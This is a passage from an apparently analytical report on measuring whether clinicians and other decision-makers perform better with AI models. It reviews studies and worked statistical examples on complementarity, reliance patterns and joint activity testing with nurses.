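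√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The radiologist in the first example corrected 50 of the classifier's errors and overturned 70 of its correct answers on 1,000 scans. The net change in accuracy was −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4.1 to 0.1. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would widen the interval to −5.2 to 1.2.

This interval accounts for chance in which scans the unit picked, but not in which radiologists it picked. If the model's benefit varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 6 points, a test of five radiologists has a standard error of at least 2.7 points, however many scans each one reads. With 20 radiologists, the minimum falls to 1.3 points.

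*Bootstrapping* can account for both. The analyst draws radiologists at random from those in the test, allowing repeats, does the same with the scans, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. A mixed-effects model can also account for both, by estimating a separate adjustment for each person and each case. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses one for a study in which 101 physicians gave six responses each. The 606 responses provide less information than 606 independent ones would, because some physicians are better than others and some cases are harder.

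Whether the person or the model is better alone is also uncertain. If radiologists score 84% and the model 85%, another sample might reverse their order. A simple solution is to test the pair against each of them separately and require it to beat both. Because the pair has to pass both tests, no correction for running two tests is needed.

A developer who tries many combinations and reports the best needs to correct for that selection. Suppose 20 displays all leave the pair exactly as accurate as the model, and each measured difference has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the errors were independent, the best display would appear to beat the model by about 2 points on average, and there would be a 40% chance that at least one display passed a test with a 2.5% false-positive rate. The developer should pick the best display on one set of cases and test it on another. The orthopaedic study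 chose its model from four candidates using the same 40 cases on which it later compared the model with physicians, which probably made the model look more accurate than it is.

### An experiment in stock control

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer cases of complementarity. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock of a product. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much incurred storage costs. The score was profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over, and any overall loss counted as zero.

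| Arm | How it worked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | A standard stock-control formula set the order | 0.376 |
| Person with formula | The person saw the formula's recommendation and decided | 0.466 |
| Language model with formula | The model saw the recommendation and decided | 0.482 |
| Person with both | The person saw both recommendations and the model's reasons, then decided | 0.534 |
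| Language model with guidance | The model decided, and the person could advise it every four periods | 0.464 |

Each participant was meant to play three products, one in each of the arms that involved people, in a random arrangement. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the language model 100 times on each product.

The pair (the person with both recommendations) scored 0.5338. The better single source scored 0.4842. That is slightly above the language model's average because the researchers picked the better source for each product before averaging. The effect is 0.5338 − 0.4842 = 0.0496, an improvement of about 10%. Baek and colleagues resampled the participants 10,000 times and got a one-sided *p*-value of 0.0001, so at most about one resample in 10,000 showed no gain.

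This is strong evidence that the pair did better on these three products with players like these, but much weaker evidence about other products, because the bootstrap resampled people and kept the products fixed. Players also left about 20 of the 207 planned games unfinished, which could bias the comparison if weaker players dropped out more often in some arms than in others.

Players in the "person alone" arm had the formula's recommendation, which Baek and colleagues reasonably defend as normal practice in stock control. The result therefore shows the effect of adding a language model when people already have a formula, and the experiment didn't measure unaided judgement. It also didn't compare the pair with every automated method. In the researchers' larger benchmark, a method in which the language model forecast demand and the formula set the order did better than the automated method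 tested in the experiment when delivery times were predictable.

People working with a model can score higher on average than either the model or the people alone, even if no individual beats both the model and their own unaided score. Suppose one player scores 75 alone, another scores 91, and the model scores 85. If the weaker player copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, they score 85 and 91. Their average of 88 is higher than the model's 85 and the players' unaided average of 83, but the weaker player only matched the model and the stronger one only matched their own unaided score.

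Baek and colleagues checked for this by comparing the pair's scores with the better of each unaided player's score and the model's. The average gain was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first was statistically significant. They also proved a lower bound on the share of people who gain. If 70% of people would score 50 or less using the better of their own play and the model, but only 30% of pairs score 50 or less, at least 40% of people must have gained. In general, with *F*ₐ(*t*) and *F*ᵦ(*t*) as the shares scoring *t* or less without and with collaboration,

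share who gain ≥ the largest value of *F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*).

The estimated bounds were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%. The first is convincing, but the others are less so because each group had only about 21 people, and the largest gap between two groups that small could easily be 15 points or more by chance. The largest gap can also never be negative, so a confidence interval above zero is weaker evidence here than usual.

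### Physicians with a language model

The best-known medical trial that also scored the model alone had a less encouraging result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

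GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians who had access to it. Those physicians scored 2 percentage points higher than unaided physicians after adjustment (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit from access but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than unaided physicians, but the interval was wide (2 to 30) because it attempted each case only three times. The researchers had also refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so prompting may explain some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians with access to it.

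GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have found more benefit from assistance. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five cases about what to do for a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

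In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) customised GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the clinician's and comment on where the two diagnoses differed. The study's 70 clinicians worked on the same six cases used in the 2024 trial.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before seeing the model's opinion | 82% |
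| Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

Both ways of working clearly beat conventional resources, so the trial shows augmentation, but neither beat the model. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the model and the assisted clinicians, but with only 30 answers from the model, that doesn't show they were equal. The order of opinions made no significant difference to the total score, although clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

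The 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who later received a second opinion, so their improvement includes any benefit from a second look. The model's second opinion may not have been independent, because the clinicians pasted in their own answers with the case. Transcripts suggested that the model used these answers despite being told to analyse the case first. A unit that wants an independent opinion should get the model's answer before giving it the person's.

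*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an exception, a trial in which the pair beat the model. Students with GPT-4o gave the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. But the 68 students worked through only three cases, and students don't normally make these diagnoses.

### An ideal decision-maker with the same information

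A pair that performs worse than the model alone may have used its information badly, or may have had no useful information to add. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish these possibilities by comparing people with an imaginary, ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's first answer and the model's answer, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and chooses between them. Unlike the oracle router, the ideal decision-maker doesn't know the correct answer.

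Suppose a radiologist and a model agree on 800 of 1,000 scans and are right on 700 of those. They disagree on the other 200, which fall into two recognisable groups.

| Disagreements | Scans | Model right | Radiologist right | Pair followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scar from an operation | 140 | 98 | 42 | 110 times |
| Scar from an operation | 60 | 12 | 48 | 30 times |

The model alone is right on 810 scans and the radiologist alone on 790. The *rational baseline*, written *R*₀, is the better of these, 81.0%. The ideal decision-maker follows the model when there is no scar and the radiologist when there is one, which gives 846 correct answers. This 84.6% is the *rational benchmark*, *R*. The most that the pair can gain by choosing well is

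Δ = *R* − *R*₀ = 3.6 percentage points.

If the pair chooses no better than randomly within each group, it gets about 816 right. Its score, *B*, is 81.6%, and it achieves (*B* − *R*₀)/Δ, or one sixth, of the possible gain.

The pair followed the model in 140 of the 200 disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so telling the radiologist to trust the model more or less would miss the point. She followed it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues call this *discrimination loss*. They calculate it by finding *R*ₘ, the best possible score for someone who follows the model just as often as the real person does:

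reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ, discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ.

Here the reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is five sixths.

Guo and colleagues applied this to published experiments. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also seeing the people's answers, so the experiment was very unlikely to find complementarity, whatever display it used. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions, pairs beat both people alone and the model alone but stayed well below the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people relied on the model too much. In the reanalysis, relying on it too often explained little of the shortfall, and most of it came from following the model on the wrong questions.

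The benchmark's weak point is estimating what an ideal decision-maker would know. When every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, the data can't show how often the model is right "in cases like this one". Treating each case as its own group gives the ideal decision-maker the answers and turns the benchmark back into the oracle router. Guo and colleagues use this method as an upper bound in their main results. They also group similar cases to get a lower bound, and report that their conclusions hold. A unit should calculate both bounds and give more weight to the lower. The benchmark, like the oracle router, allows only a choice between the two answers.

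A more basic problem, according to *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), is that many experiments never give participants enough information to work out the best decision. Someone who hears that the chance of rain is 30% should take an umbrella if getting wet is five times as bad as carrying it, and that decision is right even if the day stays dry. But a participant who doesn't know how the researcher scores the two outcomes can only guess what to aim for.

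Hullman and colleagues say a well-defined problem needs a set of possible states, a set of actions, a scoring rule and information, and participants must be able to learn how that information relates to the truth. They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. In the other 29, apparent bias may have been a reasonable response to a different goal.

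This objection applies to claims that people decided badly. A unit can still measure whether the pair made fewer serious errors without settling what each radiologist should have concluded. But if it wants to blame a radiologist for not following the model's output, it should first have told her how serious each type of error is, how common cancer is among the test scans, and how the model has performed on similar scans. She needs the same information at work, so including it doesn't make the experiment artificial.

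### Ability alone and ability with a model

An average gain also doesn't show who should work with the model. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI. They use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form,

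Pr(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)).

Suppose someone has an ability of 1 alone and 2 with a model. On a question of difficulty 0, their chance of a right answer rises from 73% to 88%. On a question of difficulty 2, it rises from 27% to 50%. The same increase in ability adds 15 percentage points on the easy question and 23 on the hard one, so a reader who compares only accuracy could mistake the effect of harder questions for better collaboration.

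In data from 667 people, the ability to work well alone and the ability to work well with AI were related but distinct. People who were better at working out what others know and think did better with AI, but not alone. Northeastern University reports that some participants asked the chatbot "Help me answer this question" without giving it the question. A hospital should therefore test its radiologists with the model rather than assume that those who are best unaided will also be best with it.

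Riedl and Weidmann found gains of 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms they are augmentation, because they are measured against people alone.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) makes a stronger claim from the same study. People improved with AI even on questions that it couldn't solve alone, which Riedl and Rosas take as evidence that the pair had information that wasn't available from either the person or the AI alone. However, a model that fails a question once may get it right when someone phrases it differently. The conversation may also have reminded people of something they already knew, which Riedl and Rosas count as synergy by definition. Synergy of this kind doesn't establish complementarity, because a pair could gain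 on the questions the model fails and lose more on the ones it gets right.

### Complementarity as evidence

Some philosophers think researchers have put too much weight on complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is only a relative standard. A pair that is right 40% of the time shows complementarity if the person and the model are each right 30% of the time alone, but no patient should rely on it. A doctor who always follows a perfect model is perfectly reliable but shows no complementarity, because nobody can improve on that model. Researchers can also measure complementarity only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so a radiologist can't use it to decide whether to trust the model on today's scan.

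Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is better treated as evidence that a way of working is reliable. They say a patient is justified in accepting the pair's answer if the process behind it usually gives adequate answers. A record of outperforming both the person alone and the model alone supports this, but so do a sensible choice of what to predict, competent staff and continued monitoring. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target.

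They also want researchers to report the size of the gain and what it cost. If *L* is the loss from errors and *c* the cost of the collaboration, the net gain is

min(*L* of person, *L* of model) − *L* of pair − λ*c*,

where λ converts the cost into units of loss. In the screening table, the pair's errors cost 238 less than the model's, but the pair needs 208 hours of reading that the model doesn't. It is worth having if the unit values an hour of a radiologist's time at less than about 1.1 needless recalls. If a radiologist has to read every scan anyway, the pair saves 246 for only 42 extra hours, and remains worthwhile up to about 5.9 needless recalls per hour. Which figure applies depends, as before, on what the unit could do instead.

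Ferrario and colleagues are right that complementarity shouldn't be the goal, but they may still overrate it as evidence for a patient. If the pair is right on 95% of cases like hers, that record is equally good evidence for its answer whether the model alone scores 94% or 96%. The model's score matters to the hospital because, at 96%, using the model alone would have been more accurate.

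## Finding out why the pair gained or lost

An experiment can show that radiologists using a model did worse than the model alone, but not why. They may have accepted its mistakes or rejected its correct answers, and a change that fixes one problem can make the other worse. To tell the two problems apart, a researcher needs to know what each radiologist thought before seeing the model's output.

### Reliance patterns

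For each case, the researcher records whether the person's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer were right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives a three-digit code called the *reliance pattern*. If a radiologist at first clears a woman who has cancer, the model flags her scan, and the radiologist clears her anyway, the pattern is 010.

| Pattern | Plain name | What happened |
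|---|---|---|
| 111 | Shared success | Both were right, and the person kept the answer |
| 101 | Correct override | The person was right and rejected the model's wrong answer |
| 011 | Correct switch | The person was wrong and adopted the model's right answer |
| 001 | Rescue | Both were wrong, but the final answer was right |
| 110 | Lost agreement | Both were right, but the final answer was wrong |
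| 100 | Wrong switch | The person gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one |
| 010 | Wrong override | The person was wrong and rejected the model's right answer |
| 000 | Shared failure | Both were wrong, and so was the final answer |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three sets of names for these patterns. In one set, a correct switch is called "beneficial over-reliance", which is an odd term because the person was right to switch. Another set ignores the person's first answer, so 011 and 111 both count as appropriate reliance. This loses information, because the model changed the outcome in 011 and only confirmed it in 111.

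### Human and algorithmic correction

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use the patterns to define two kinds of correction. *Human correction* means that correct overrides (101) outnumber wrong ones (010). *Algorithmic correction* means that correct switches (011) outnumber wrong ones (100). The researchers prove that a pair shows complementarity if and only if it has both kinds of correction, provided that the final answer always follows the person and the model when they agree.

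The proof needs nothing more than subtraction. The pair is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the model is right in the four with 1 in the middle. Patterns 011 and 111 are in both groups and cancel out. If each code stands for the share of cases with that pattern, then

pair − model = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001).

The person is right in the four patterns that begin with 1, so in the same way

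pair − person = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001).

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive, which is the general condition that Campagner and colleagues state as their Theorem 4. The bracket that both equations share, 110 − 001, is a penalty for departing from agreed answers. It becomes a bonus when rescues outnumber lost agreements. If the final answer never departs from an agreed one, the bracket is zero and only the two kinds of correction matter. (This reading assumes a yes-or-no question. With more options, a person and a model can both be wrong without agreeing, though the subtraction still works.)

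To find out whether the pair beats both the person and the model, a designer often needs to check only one of the equations. If the model is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the model must also beat the person, so the first equation is enough. The second is enough if the person is more accurate.

These equations are accounting identities. They hold for any set of answers, so they can locate a gain or loss but can't predict one. A unit considering a new display can't use them to work out how many wrong overrides the display would prevent. Campagner and colleagues claim too much when they call a clinical study "empirical validation" of their theorem, because no data could have contradicted it.

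### Knee scans and spinal X-rays

The seven clinical studies are still useful as examples of how to read the counts. In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw a model's advice and then made a final decision. For example, radiologists looked for injuries in knee MRI scans in one study, and orthopaedists looked for fractures in spine X-rays in another.

| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
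| Decisions | 1,548 | 288 |
| Person alone | 76% | 79% |
| Model alone | 80% | 78% |
| Pair | 77% | 88% |
| Correct and wrong overrides (101, 010) | 202, 238 | 45, 9 |
| Correct and wrong switches (011, 100) | 46, 21 | 38, 5 |
| Lost agreements and rescues (110, 001) | 11, 1 | 16, 10 |

In the knee study, the pair scored 3.0 percentage points below the model, a difference of (202 − 238) − (11 − 1) = −46 answers. It scored 1.0 point above the radiologists alone, a difference of (46 − 21) − (11 − 1) = 15 answers. The pair therefore showed augmentation but not complementarity.

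Human correction was missing because the radiologists rejected so much good advice, not because they failed to catch the model's errors. They kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the model was wrong, but switched in only 46 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the model was right. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found the same problem using an index of *self-anchoring*, the tendency to stick to one's own wrong answer. The index is 1 when people reject right advice as often as they adopt it, and it was 6.94 for the knee study.

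The orthopaedists did well at both. They held firm in 45 of the 50 cases where only they were right, and switched in 38 of the 47 where only the model was right. Departing from agreed answers lost them a net 16 − 10 = 6 right answers. The pair therefore got (45 − 9) − 6 = 30 more answers right than the model alone, a gain of 10.4 percentage points, and (38 − 5) − 6 = 27 more than the orthopaedists alone, a gain of 9.4 points.

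Such a large gain deserves some caution because the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. If each had read each image once, there would be only 84 decisions, so the 288 presumably include repeated readings. Twelve images are too few to tell how the pair would do on future patients.

### All seven studies

The other five studies used recordings of heartbeats and videos from inside the bowel.

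| Task | Person, model, pair | Correct and wrong overrides | Correct and wrong switches | Lost agreements and rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns | 59%, 70%, 66% | 71, 102 | 71, 12 | 0, 1 |
| Bleeding risk | 73%, 83%, 78% | 410, 649 | 376, 75 | 53, 4 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78%, 81%, 80% | 336, 350 | 184, 61 | 10, 3 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83%, 80%, 84% | 494, 345 | 174, 141 | 15, 52 |
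| Colorectal lesions | 77%, 73%, 80% | 954, 251 | 827, 540 | 173, 245 |

The pair showed complementarity in three of the seven: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians and there was no human correction. All seven showed algorithmic correction, and the pair beat the clinicians alone every time.

Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but their counts don't support this. In the four failures, clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of the disagreements where one side was right. They rejected about 85% to 91% of the wrong advice when their first answer was right, but adopted only 16% to 41% of the right advice when their first answer was wrong. If anything, the models had too little influence. The simpler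 explanation is that a stronger model is right in most disagreements, so people who usually keep their own answer lose more than they gain.

The size of a pair's loss also matters. The pair judging bleeding risk got 288 fewer answers right than the model, a loss of 5.6 percentage points. The pair looking for small-bowel lesions got 21 fewer right out of 4,480, a loss of about half a percentage point that could easily be due to chance. Both count as failures of human correction, but a designer has a clear problem to fix only in the bleeding study.

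The ulcerative colitis result supports the model less strongly than the total gain implies. The pair got 70 more answers right than the clinicians alone, and 37 of these came from having more rescues than lost agreements. In a rescue, the model's answer was also wrong, so a second look may have helped more than the model did.

### Appropriate reliance as a measure

If reliance were perfectly appropriate, every final answer to a yes-or-no question would be right. Since nobody manages this, researchers need a measure of how close people come. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios:

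relative AI reliance = 011 / (011 + 010),

relative self-reliance = 101 / (101 + 100).

*Relative AI reliance* is how often people adopt correct advice after starting with a wrong answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Campagner and colleagues treat reliance as appropriate if both ratios are above one half. Appropriate reliance in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pair to achieve complementarity.

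In an invented example, a radiologist and a model read 1,000 scans. Both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 40, and she keeps the agreed answer on all of these. Only the model is right on another 200, and she switches to its answer on 120 of them. Only she is right on the remaining 60, and she keeps her own answer on 45. Her relative AI reliance is 60% and her relative self-reliance is 75%, so her reliance is appropriate. But the pair is right on 700 + 120 + 45 = 865 scans, while the model alone is right on 900. When only the model is right, she chooses wrongly 40% of the time, which is better than a coin toss, but there are 200 of these scans. She therefore overrides the model wrongly on 80 scans and correctly on only 45.

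The ulcerative colitis study had the opposite result. Clinicians adopted correct advice in only 174 of 519 cases (34%), so their reliance was not appropriate by this standard. The pair still outperformed both the clinicians alone and the model alone.

Schemmer and colleagues avoid the mismatch by calling reliance appropriate only if the pair beats both the person alone and the model alone. This definition is consistent, but it makes appropriate reliance mean the same thing as complementarity. The ratios are more useful for describing what people did, with the accuracies reported beside them.

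Guo and colleagues point out a contradiction that arises when researchers look at only one kind of mistake. If a pair beats the person but not the model, the person would have done better by always following the model, which suggests that she relied on it too little. Researchers who examine the model's errors find that she accepted many of them, and conclude that she relied on it too much. Counting both wrong overrides and wrong switches, as in the knee study, shows which mistake lowered the pair's accuracy more.

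Knowing how often people follow the model isn't enough either, since they may follow it on the wrong cases. Accuracy can also improve when judgement doesn't, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025). Suppose a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases. Someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will be right 50% of the time if she follows it on half the cases, and 66% of the time if she follows it on 90% of them. A new display may therefore raise accuracy only by making people follow the model more often.

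### Matching the repair to the pattern

| Common pattern | What to check | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong override (010) | Does she know how often the model is right when they disagree? | Tell her its record in past disagreements, and show evidence she can check |
| Wrong switch (100) | Could she have recognised the error with more time or practice? | Show evidence without a verdict, add a pause, or practise on the model's known failures |
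| Lost agreement (110) | Why did she abandon an answer that the model had confirmed? | Ask her to confirm before she departs from an agreed answer |
| Shared failure (000) | What information did both lack? | Obtain that information, or ask a specialist |

The obvious place to start with the knee radiologists is their record. When they overrode the model after a disagreement, they were right only 46% of the time, and they may well have assumed they were right more often. When people misjudge how good a model is, Guo and colleagues suggest showing them its accuracy on past cases. In their reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people who saw the model's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a heat map explaining its predictions.

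Explanations might reduce wrong overrides too. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing a model's answer. When the model also highlighted the words that had influenced it, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a borderline statistically significant difference. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could be chance. However, the researchers chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, which gave people more reason than usual to reject its advice.

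There is less reason to expect explanations to prevent wrong switches. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise wrong advice. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

A compulsory pause, which is a form of cognitive forcing, is a better candidate for reducing wrong switches. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance, and displays of the model's uncertainty among those that had no effect. However, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that cognitive forcing can also lead people to reject more right advice. A pause would therefore have been a poor choice for the knee radiologists, who made 238 wrong overrides and only 21 wrong switches.

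The radiologists might have done better if they had seen the advice before answering. In the original experiment, reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) showed them the advice from the start on half of the cases. The researchers ran a similar comparison with heartbeat recordings, and report that accuracy was higher when the advice came first, and higher than that of either the clinicians or the model alone. Committing to an answer may have made people reluctant to change it. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on who should answer first, so a unit with many wrong overrides should test both orders.

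Software could easily prevent lost agreements by closing a case as soon as the person and the model agree, but this would also prevent rescues. In the spinal X-ray study, it would have prevented 16 lost agreements and 10 rescues, for a net gain of six right answers. In the colitis study it would have lost 37 right answers, and in the colorectal study 72. A unit should therefore count its own rescues before it lets software close these cases.

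After any repair, the unit has to count all eight patterns again. If a new display prevents 60 wrong overrides but also 70 correct ones, the pair gets ten fewer answers right, even though the radiologists now follow good advice more often.

### What the counts require

Reliance patterns need a recorded first answer, which a unit won't have if its software shows the model's marks from the start. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show how to recover part of the information. Let *F* be the pair's accuracy, *M* the model's accuracy and *A* the share of final answers that match the model's. Then

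share of model errors corrected, out of all cases = (1 + *F* − *M* − *A*) / 2,

share of right model answers spoiled, out of all cases = (1 + *M* − *F* − *A*) / 2.

If the model is right on 85% of scans, the pair is right on 83%, and the pair's answer matches the model's on 88%, then the radiologist corrected the model on 5% of scans and replaced its right answer with a wrong one on 7%. But the unit can't tell what she would have answered without the model, so it can't count how often she gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

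The patterns also depend heavily on the ground truth. On a yes-or-no question, a mistake in the reference answer reverses all three digits, so a correct override is recorded as a wrong one. In the knee study, if the reference were wrong in 19 of the 238 cases recorded as wrong overrides, there would be 221 correct overrides and 219 wrong ones, and human correction would be present. Disagreements therefore deserve a second check of the ground truth, as long as the checkers don't know which side gave which answer.

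Even a fairly large study can have too few overrides to show whether they are right more often than wrong. If overrides in the knee study were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as 202 to 238 would still occur about 9% of the time. That calculation treats every decision as independent, which overstates the evidence when the same few radiologists made them all. If 60% of a radiologist's overrides are right, a unit needs about 200 of them to show reliably that the true figure is above half. If she disagrees with the model on 5% of scans and overrides it in half of those, she would have to read about 8,000 scans to produce 200 overrides.

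Finally, five of the seven clinical studies used simulated models, whose advice the researchers had arranged in advance. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real models, and both showed complementarity, while only one of the other five did. Two studies are too few to show that real models make complementarity more likely, especially as the clinicians in both were more accurate than the model. But real models may help because a real model tends to fail on particular kinds of image, which clinicians can learn to recognise. A simulated model's errors have no such pattern if researchers scatter them at random.

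## Testing the pair on cases where the model is wrong

Counts of reliance patterns describe only the cases tested. If the model misled people on just two or three of them, the counts are weak evidence of what happens when the model is badly wrong. A hospital can find out by including cases on which the model fails and checking whether the people using it notice.

### How an average hides a failure

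Suppose nurses assess 10,000 ward patients using a model that predicts which of them are about to need emergency care. The model gives good advice for 95% of the patients, which raises the nurses' accuracy on those cases from 90% to 93%. For the other 5%, the advice is misleading, and the nurses' accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

| | Good advice (9,500 patients) | Misleading advice (500 patients) | Total |
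|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without the model | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes with the model | 665 | 250 | 915 |
| Cost without the model | 950 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Cost with the model | 665 | 2,500 | 3,165 |

Average accuracy rises from 90% to about 90.9%, so the model looks slightly useful. In the cost rows, each mistake in the first group is assumed to be a needless call to a doctor and counts as 1, while each mistake in the second is assumed to be a missed emergency and counts as 10. With those weights, the model more than doubles the harm. It would do net harm even if a missed emergency were only one and a half times as bad as a needless call.

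An average weighted by the seriousness of each error would have exposed the problem, but it still needs enough misleading cases to be reliable. A random test of 200 patients would include only about ten from the 5% for whom the model's advice is misleading. If one type of failure affects 1% of patients, there is a 13% chance that the test would include none of them. Any average also applies to only one mix of patients. If new monitoring equipment made misleading advice twice as common, the hospital couldn't work out the effect unless it had kept the results for the two groups separate.

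### Graceful extensibility

When pulled, a ductile metal bar stretches visibly before it breaks, while a brittle one snaps with little warning. David Woods and John Wreathall applied this comparison to organisations in 2008. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) defines *brittleness* as a rapid fall in performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. *Graceful extensibility* is the opposite, the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges those limits. For example, an emergency department might call in extra staff and postpone less urgent treatment after a major accident. Woods (2015) distinguishes this from recovery after a shock, another of his four meanings of "resilience".

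A system close to its limits may still appear to work well. Woods uses the term *saturation* for the point at which current demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond. A nurse who needs two minutes per patient on a quiet night and six on a bad one may be equally accurate on both, but on the bad night she has no time for another emergency. A test should therefore record time as well as accuracy. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* recommends examining how people and machines balance the two as difficulty increases.

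Woods also claims that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. That is hard to establish as a general rule, but it is a good reason to look for a system's limits before they affect patients.

### How to run a joint activity test

*Joint activity testing* applies this idea to people and models. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University have been developing it since 2020. As Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, it measures how well people and the machine perform together as the challenge increases.

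The hospital starts by running the model on old cases with known outcomes, which takes none of the nurses' time. It ranks the cases by the size of the model's error and picks some with small errors, some with medium errors and some with large ones. The cases should also vary in how hard they are for nurses. If the model is wrong only on cases that nurses also find hard, the test can't show whether the model also worsens their judgement on easy cases.

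Nurses then assess the cases without the model and with each version of the display the hospital is considering. The hospital rotates the versions among the nurses, as in the earlier three-condition comparison.

Finally, the analyst plots performance against the challenge. The invented results below are for five patients who all later had an emergency, so a lower prediction is worse.

| Model's predicted risk | Nurses right without the model | Nurses right with the model |
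|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 70% | 78% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 79% | 55% |
| 10% | 81% | 25% |

The model helps when its prediction is above 50% and does harm when it is below. The analyst should check both where this change happens and how steeply accuracy falls below that point. Assisted nurses lose 15 percentage points of accuracy as the prediction drops from 90% to 50%, and another 55 as it drops from 50% to 10%. Nurses without the model did about as well on the last two patients as on the others, so those patients weren't harder to assess.

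Morey and Rayo designed the method partly to anticipate situations that nobody has tested. Such predictions are risky with a brittle system, whose performance may drop suddenly. A straight line through the first three results would predict 65% accuracy for the last patient, when the true figure is 25%. The test therefore has to include some cases where the model fails severely.

### The nurse experiment

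In June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods published a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Most of their laboratory's earlier projects were much smaller, with 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Every case included a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment had four conditions:

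- no help from AI;
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, shown as a solid red bar;
- annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't.

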